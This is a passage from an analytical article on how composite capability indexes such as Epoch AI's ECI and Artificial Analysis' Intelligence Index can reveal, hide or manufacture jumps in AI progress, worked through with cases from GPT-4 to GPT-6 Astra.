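| Gopher | DeepMind | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
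| GLaM | Google | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9 to 127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |

The index rose by 14.6 points in the 97 days between Gopher and GPT-3.5, which is a rate of about 55 points a year. GPT-4 came almost exactly a year after GPT-3.5, so the formula gives:

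$$\text{years of progress} = \frac{125.8-118.6}{55} - 1.0 \approx -0.9$$

By this calculation, GPT-4 was almost a year behind the trend. But a rate based on four models in three months is a poor predictor of the next year's progress, and nobody would have expected the index to rise by 55 points in 2022.

As in the benchmark count, the result depends on which date we use for GPT-3.5. If we use the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the rate before GPT-4 falls to about 15 points a year and GPT-4 is 0.2 years ahead. If we instead use 8.3 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the average rate from December 2021 to April 2024, GPT-4 is 0.1 years behind with the March date for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 years ahead with the November date. This slower rate isn't really a prior trend, because it includes GPT-4 and the year after it.

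The intervals are wider than any of these differences. GPT-3.5's spans 18 points and Megatron-Turing NLG's spans 33, which is more than two years of progress even at the fast recent rate. Epoch AI warns that the early data are highly uncertain and advises caution with any ECI estimate from before 2023. The index therefore puts GPT-4 about where the seven benchmarks did, somewhere near the trend and possibly some months ahead.

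HellaSwag, which accounted for GPT-4's one large jump, has little influence on this result because it is one of dozens of benchmarks in the index. Someone who thinks the HellaSwag gain was important would see that as a fault, but the reason to use an index is to prevent one odd benchmark from determining the result.

GPT-4 does stand out for the length of its lead, which lasted 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days, and that the median was about seven weeks. We would expect a long lead from a model well ahead of trend, but it could also mean that competitors were slow. The exact length is also uncertain, because Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, and Claude 3 Opus was ahead by only 0.3 points.

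A gap of that size is much smaller than the noise. Epoch AI scores the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately, and the June version is 4.3 points lower, or about eight months of progress on the non-reasoning trend. The June version may have been somewhat worse, but the two versions also have different sets of benchmark scores, and their uncertainty intervals overlap.

### The first reasoning models

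GPT-4's long lead made the next large gain look enormous. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose by only 3.8 points, or 3.0 a year. Then o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, which was 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 84 days:

$$\frac{6.6}{3.0} - 0.23 \approx 2.0 \text{ years}$$

A straight line fitted to the five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet puts o1-mini even further ahead, by 3.2 years. o1-mini is 4.8 standard errors above that line. With so few earlier records, chance would produce a gap that large slightly less than 1% of the time.

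The number of years is inflated because the rate of 3.0 points a year depends on GPT-4's uncertain score. If GPT-4's true score were 120.8, the lower end of its interval, the past rate would be 7.2 points a year and o1-mini would be 0.7 years ahead. On Epoch AI's non-reasoning line, which also uses later models, o1-mini is 0.6 years ahead. So o1-mini was probably at least half a year ahead of the earlier trend, slightly more than the highest estimate for Claude Fable 5.2.

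The next record came three months later, when o1 scored 6.0 points higher. At the old rate of 3.0 points a year, that was a second jump of 1.7 years. AI Impacts starts a new trend after two jumps in a row, and Epoch AI did much the same by fitting a separate line to reasoning models. On the new line, o1-mini is slightly behind trend and o1 is six weeks ahead. Until more releases arrive, you can't tell from the data alone whether you're seeing a jump or the start of a faster trend.

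The break might also have come earlier. In its extended data, which ended in December 2025, Epoch AI searched for the date that best divides the records into a slow period and a fast one. The best date was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-mini, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Two lines fitted better than one in about 90% of resampled datasets by one criterion, and in about 80% by a stricter one. But the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. So the index gives fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about which release started the speedup.

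### Indexes that developers build for themselves

AI companies now calculate similar indexes to check their own progress. They have a particular reason to look for a jump, because an index that suddenly rises faster might mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate but that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, and concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. It said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, had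 told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The index doesn't show which of these two explanations is right. A model that is above trend because of a larger training run gets the same score as one that is above trend because AI agents ran better experiments. Telling the causes apart would take other evidence, such as how much computing power went into each model.

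Anthropic uses a version of the ECI in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, for a total of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Because few models have scores in both sets, the two scales are only loosely connected, and scores on Anthropic's index aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Mythos Preview first of ten models on Anthropic's index, with a score of 159.2.

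Anthropic tests for a change of pace with a slope ratio. It picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before that model and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up.

The result depends on the breakpoint. In a rough calculation with Epoch AI's public scores, we can measure each slope from its first and last records, with Claude Fable 5.2's 174 as the end of the later period. The ratio of the slopes is about 1.3 if the break is at GPT-5, 1.4 if it is at GPT-5.5 Pro, and almost 1.9 if it is at Claude Fable 5. The later the break, the more the result depends on the final score. A ratio calculated on the day of a release is therefore close to a test of whether that one model was a jump, and it still has the refitting problem.

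Anthropic's index score for Mythos Preview was also more uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, as with the 95% score in the FrontierMath example. Internal benchmarks were supposed to help, since a company can write harder ones, but even with hundreds of them, few were near the model's level.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a large increase in capabilities. In the May comparison, the model's estimated lead was five to seven months on Anthropic's index but only about one month on Epoch AI's. Both indexes use the same kind of statistical model, so most of the difference between the estimates probably comes from their benchmarks.

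## Can the make-up of an index create or hide a jump?

With an index, an analyst doesn't have to search dozens of benchmarks for a jump, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks and their weights. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice in the week that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from zero to six points in four days.

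The Intelligence Index is simpler than the ECI. Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks, puts each result on a scale from 0 to 100, and takes a weighted average.

### Three versions in one week

On 3 September, Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, the same as Sol. The firm's launch post now shows later figures, but Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted the original version, which put Astra five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, lists the scores to one decimal place as 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1.

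Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.2 the next day, and Astra's lead over Sol became 4 points. Version 4.3, launched on 7 September, gave Astra 53 and Sol 47, tying Astra with Fable 5.1 for first place. All the scores fell because the new tasks were harder, but across the two updates Sol's fell by 14 points and Astra's by only 8.

The table shows each benchmark's percentage weight in the three versions. The August update to version 4.1.1 mainly replaced the models that grade answers, so the first column uses the weights that Artificial Analysis published for version 4.1 in June.

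| Benchmark | What it tests | 4.1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | office tasks from 44 occupations | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | technical work through a command line | 16 | 10 | 10 (new edition) |
| τ³-Banking | conversations with bank customers | 14 | 5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level academic questions | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | factual knowledge | 8 | 10 | 10 |
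| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | declining to answer instead of guessing wrongly | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 6 | – | – |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| CritPt | physics problems | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Briefcase | office projects that span several weeks | – | 15 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | – | 10 | 10 |
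| AutomationBench-AA | business tasks across several apps | – | – | 5 |

Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it, and described the new tasks as closer to real work. It also wanted more private test sets because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Private material made up 20% of the index's weight in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2 and 45% in 4.3.

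### Where the six points came from

The published weights and scores are enough to estimate where Astra's gain came from. Each benchmark contributes its weight times the difference between the two models' scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%, so the benchmark contributed 19.2 × 0.10 = 1.9 points.

The table is a calculation from scores that Artificial Analysis published, not a breakdown by the firm itself.

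| Benchmark in version 4.3 | Sol to Astra | Weight | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | hallucination rate from 92% to 51% | 5% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 39.9% to 59.1% | 10% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | up about 90 Elo points | 15% | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 60% to 69% | 5% | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | up 4 percentage points | 10% | +0.4 |
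| GDP.pdf | 27% to 31% | 10% | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | down about 45 Elo points | 10% | −0.2 |
| SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and AA-LCR | the remainder | 35% | +0.3 |
| Total | 47 to 53 | 100% | +6 |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a 90-point difference in Elo becomes 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The table assumes the same conversion for GDPval-AA. The remainder could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.4 because the firm rounds its totals.

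Two benchmarks with 15% of the weight produced about two-thirds of the gain. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, and Astra's lead of about 13 tasks there accounts for almost a third of the six-point gain.

The other large contribution came from the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer. This matters to anyone who relies on the answers. But Astra's accuracy rose by only four points, so the model mostly got better at declining, which some people wouldn't count as a gain in intelligence.

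The same arithmetic explains why Astra gained almost nothing on version 4.1.1. With the older weights, the better AA-Omniscience results would have added about 2.0 points and the GDPval-AA drop would have taken away about 0.5. The total gain was 0.3, so the other seven benchmarks combined must have lowered Astra's index score by about 1.2 points.

The gain therefore grew by 5.7 points between version 4.1.1 and version 4.3. Tests new to the index, including the new edition of Terminal-Bench, account for about 3.4 of those points. Another 0.7 came from changing the weights of AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA, and the remaining 1.6 came from removing or reweighting tests on which Astra had been slightly behind Sol overall.

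### Had the old version hidden a real gain?

The old index probably had little room left at the top. One sign is how little it separated Astra's settings. OpenAI lets users choose how much effort the model spends on reasoning, and more effort normally gives better results. On version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* shows Astra at 57 with low effort and 61 with maximum effort. It shows GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, at 34 and 52, so the old benchmarks could still tell weak models apart. Astra's range widened from four points to seven on version 4.3, and it is 14 on the current version.

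Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Sol scored 162, which also supports a real gain. The four-point difference is about three and a half months of progress on the index's trend for reasoning models.

There is also reason to be wary of the six points. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, the test of office work, and Artificial Analysis had just halved that test's weight. It noted that Astra took about 24 steps per task on the test, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so Astra may have stopped too early.

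The firm's separate index for coding agents moved in the same way. Astra led Sol by 2 points on 3 September and by 7 points on 9 September, and most of the 7-point lead came from Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Artificial Analysis also released the update at an awkward time, one day after the launch of OpenAI's new flagship, which its index had ranked level with the old one. The firm wrote that it had planned parts of the update for months and had held changes back to keep the index stable through major launches. No published evidence shows that the result prompted the update, and dropping a saturated benchmark is sensible whatever the result. But if the firm would have waited longer after a less surprising score, this is a case of Gelman and Loken's forking paths, where the analysis depends on how the data came out. Updating the index on a fixed schedule would remove this doubt.

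The choice of version matters less if we compare Astra with the frontier. Astra was 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1 and level with it on version 4.3. Because the frontier had been rising, Astra was not ahead of trend on either version. The new index created a large gain over OpenAI's previous model, but that gain doesn't count as a jump under the years-of-progress formula.

Even Astra's gain over Sol depends on the effort setting. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* shows a gap of 6 points at maximum effort, 11 at medium and 12 at low, though some of these scores may be estimates. Medium is Astra's default, so people who never changed it may have noticed a bigger improvement than the headline figure.

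### How an average dilutes a jump

An index can also hide a jump that is obvious on a single benchmark. Suppose an index averages 20 benchmarks equally, all rising by 20 points a year. A new model is on trend on 19 of them and 40 points above trend on the last, which puts it two years ahead on that benchmark. The index rises by an extra 40/20 = 2 points, or about five weeks of progress.

That suits an index of general ability, but someone who is worried about one dangerous skill should look at that skill directly.

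A benchmark that isn't in the index doesn't affect the score. According to Willison, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from Sol's 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from Sol's 30.3%. Both test the ability to attack software, and none of the three September versions of the index includes either. Astra could therefore have received the same score from Artificial Analysis without making any progress in hacking.

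Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, similarly leaves out some of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index. This helps explain how Claude Mythos Preview could be seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity but only about one month ahead on the ECI.

### How a fitted index treats a specialist

A fitted index such as the ECI has no fixed weights, but it dilutes a specialist's jump in much the same way. A model's index value is the single ability estimate that best fits all of its scores, so the ordinary scores limit how far one outstanding score can raise it.

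Suppose again that an on-trend model should score 50% on each of 20 benchmarks. A specialist scores 90% on one and 50% on the rest. If all the benchmarks have the same slope, the specialist's best-fitting ability is the one whose expected score equals its average, 52%. With a slope of 0.1, that ability is 0.8 points above the on-trend model's, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

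The result changes if the specialist's best benchmark has a steeper slope than the others, because the fit gives more weight to steep benchmarks. With a slope of 0.2 on that benchmark and 0.1 on the rest, the specialist gains 1.4 points, or about five weeks.

The result changes much more if most of the scores are missing. If the specialist has only the minimum of four results, from its best benchmark and three others, its average is 60% and it comes out 4.1 points above trend. That equals three and a half months of progress, though the model's abilities have not changed. A fitted index can therefore exaggerate a jump soon after a release, when few results are in and the developer has chosen many of them.

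Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are a partial remedy. Epoch AI calculates a model's index for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks. A model that scores above 95% on all of them, or all but one, therefore gets no index score for that field, though it may be the most interesting case.

### Scores that change after the release

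In October 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 167 on its index, narrowly ahead of GPT-6 Astra. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, Epoch AI gave the previous high as 169, held by Astra, which had passed Opus 5.5 without any new release.

Refitting the index can create or hide a jump. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a set of results that Epoch AI updates periodically, and each update changes the estimated difficulties as well as the abilities. Suppose a model scored 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and an estimated difficulty of 160. That score alone implies an ability of 164. If other models then do worse on the benchmark than expected, the fit may raise its difficulty to 163, and the same score would imply an ability of 167.

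An index's scale can also stretch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as Epoch adds benchmarks. If new data shrink the estimated gap between the two models by 5%, all the other distances on the scale grow to compensate, and a model at 166 moves to 130 + 36/0.95 = 167.9.

A stretch alone can't explain what happened to Astra, because it would have raised Opus 5.5 by at least as much and kept it in front. Something must have affected one model more than the other. Likely causes are new benchmark results for Astra and new difficulty estimates for benchmarks on which it did well. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have explained this particular change.

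GPT-5.5 Pro's score has also risen. It was first published in April as 159, with a 90% interval from 155 to 161, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart*. ProPakistani reported 160 in June, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. By September the score was 161.7, above the original interval. The total rise of 2.7 points equals more than two months of progress.

Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also rose after their first scores. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but if first scores tend to be low, a new model's lead will look smaller on launch day than after a few updates.

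The lower estimate of Fable 5.2's lead, about two months, is better than the five months measured from the September trend line. It compares Fable 5.2's score with the previous high of 169, which was Astra's updated score, so both scores come from the same version of the index.

### Varying the weights and freezing the version

Statisticians who build indexes of things like national competitiveness have had these problems for decades. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends testing how the results change with different indicators, scaling methods and weights.

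Here is a test of that kind on Astra's gain over Sol, using the benchmark differences from version 4.3:

| Change to the index | Astra's gain over Sol |
|---|---|
| Published weights | 6.0 |
| Equal weights for all 11 components | 7.5 |
| Without the hallucination rate | 4.2 |
| Without Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Without either of them | 2.4 |
| Without GDPval-AA | 6.9 |
| Every weight up or down by as much as half, least favourable to Astra | 3.3 |
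| Every weight up or down by as much as half, most favourable to Astra | 10.7 |

The calculation assumes Astra gained equally on the four benchmarks in the remainder, so the true range could be somewhat wider. Still, Astra is ahead of Sol in every row, and even the least favourable weights give a gain well above the 0.3 points on version 4.1.1. Most of the change came from the choice of tasks. Whether Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a better test than its predecessor, for example, therefore matters more to judging the size of Astra's improvement than whether it deserves 10% or 8% of the weight.

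Keeping the old version of an index running for a while also helps. If Artificial Analysis had published Astra's scores on versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 side by side, readers could have seen that the result depended on the tasks. Instead, each new version replaces the published scores. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model designs, stores the older scores separately. Raschka (2026) warns that a difference between scores from two versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

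The Intelligence Index has had eight versions since June 2026, counting small updates, and none of the nine benchmarks in version 4.1.1 remains in its original form. Astra scored 61 and then 53 on earlier versions and 57 on the current one, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. On a single graph, the model would appear to get worse and then recover.

Even a small update to an index can noticeably change one model's score. When Artificial Analysis changed its grading models in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

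A new version of an index also breaks the trend, because the years-of-progress formula needs at least two earlier scores on the same metric. A version therefore has to cover enough older models before we can use it to tell whether a new model is ahead of trend. On 2 November, 87 models in Raschka's gallery had a matching Artificial Analysis page, but only 15 of them had a score on version 5.0, which came out in October.

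An analyst using a fitted index could freeze the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes the day before a release and estimate only the new model's ability. The score would then be comparable with the trend line, and later updates couldn't change the launch-day result. But the new model may score near the maximum on the frozen benchmarks. To add a harder one, the analyst would first have to estimate its difficulty from older models' scores, which is possible only if someone has tested them on it.

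Epoch AI's launch discussion also mentions a plan to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks. People who disagree with Epoch AI's selection could see whether a release still stands out on theirs. But anyone could also try many subsets and publish the most flattering one, so users would need to show that they chose their subset before the release.
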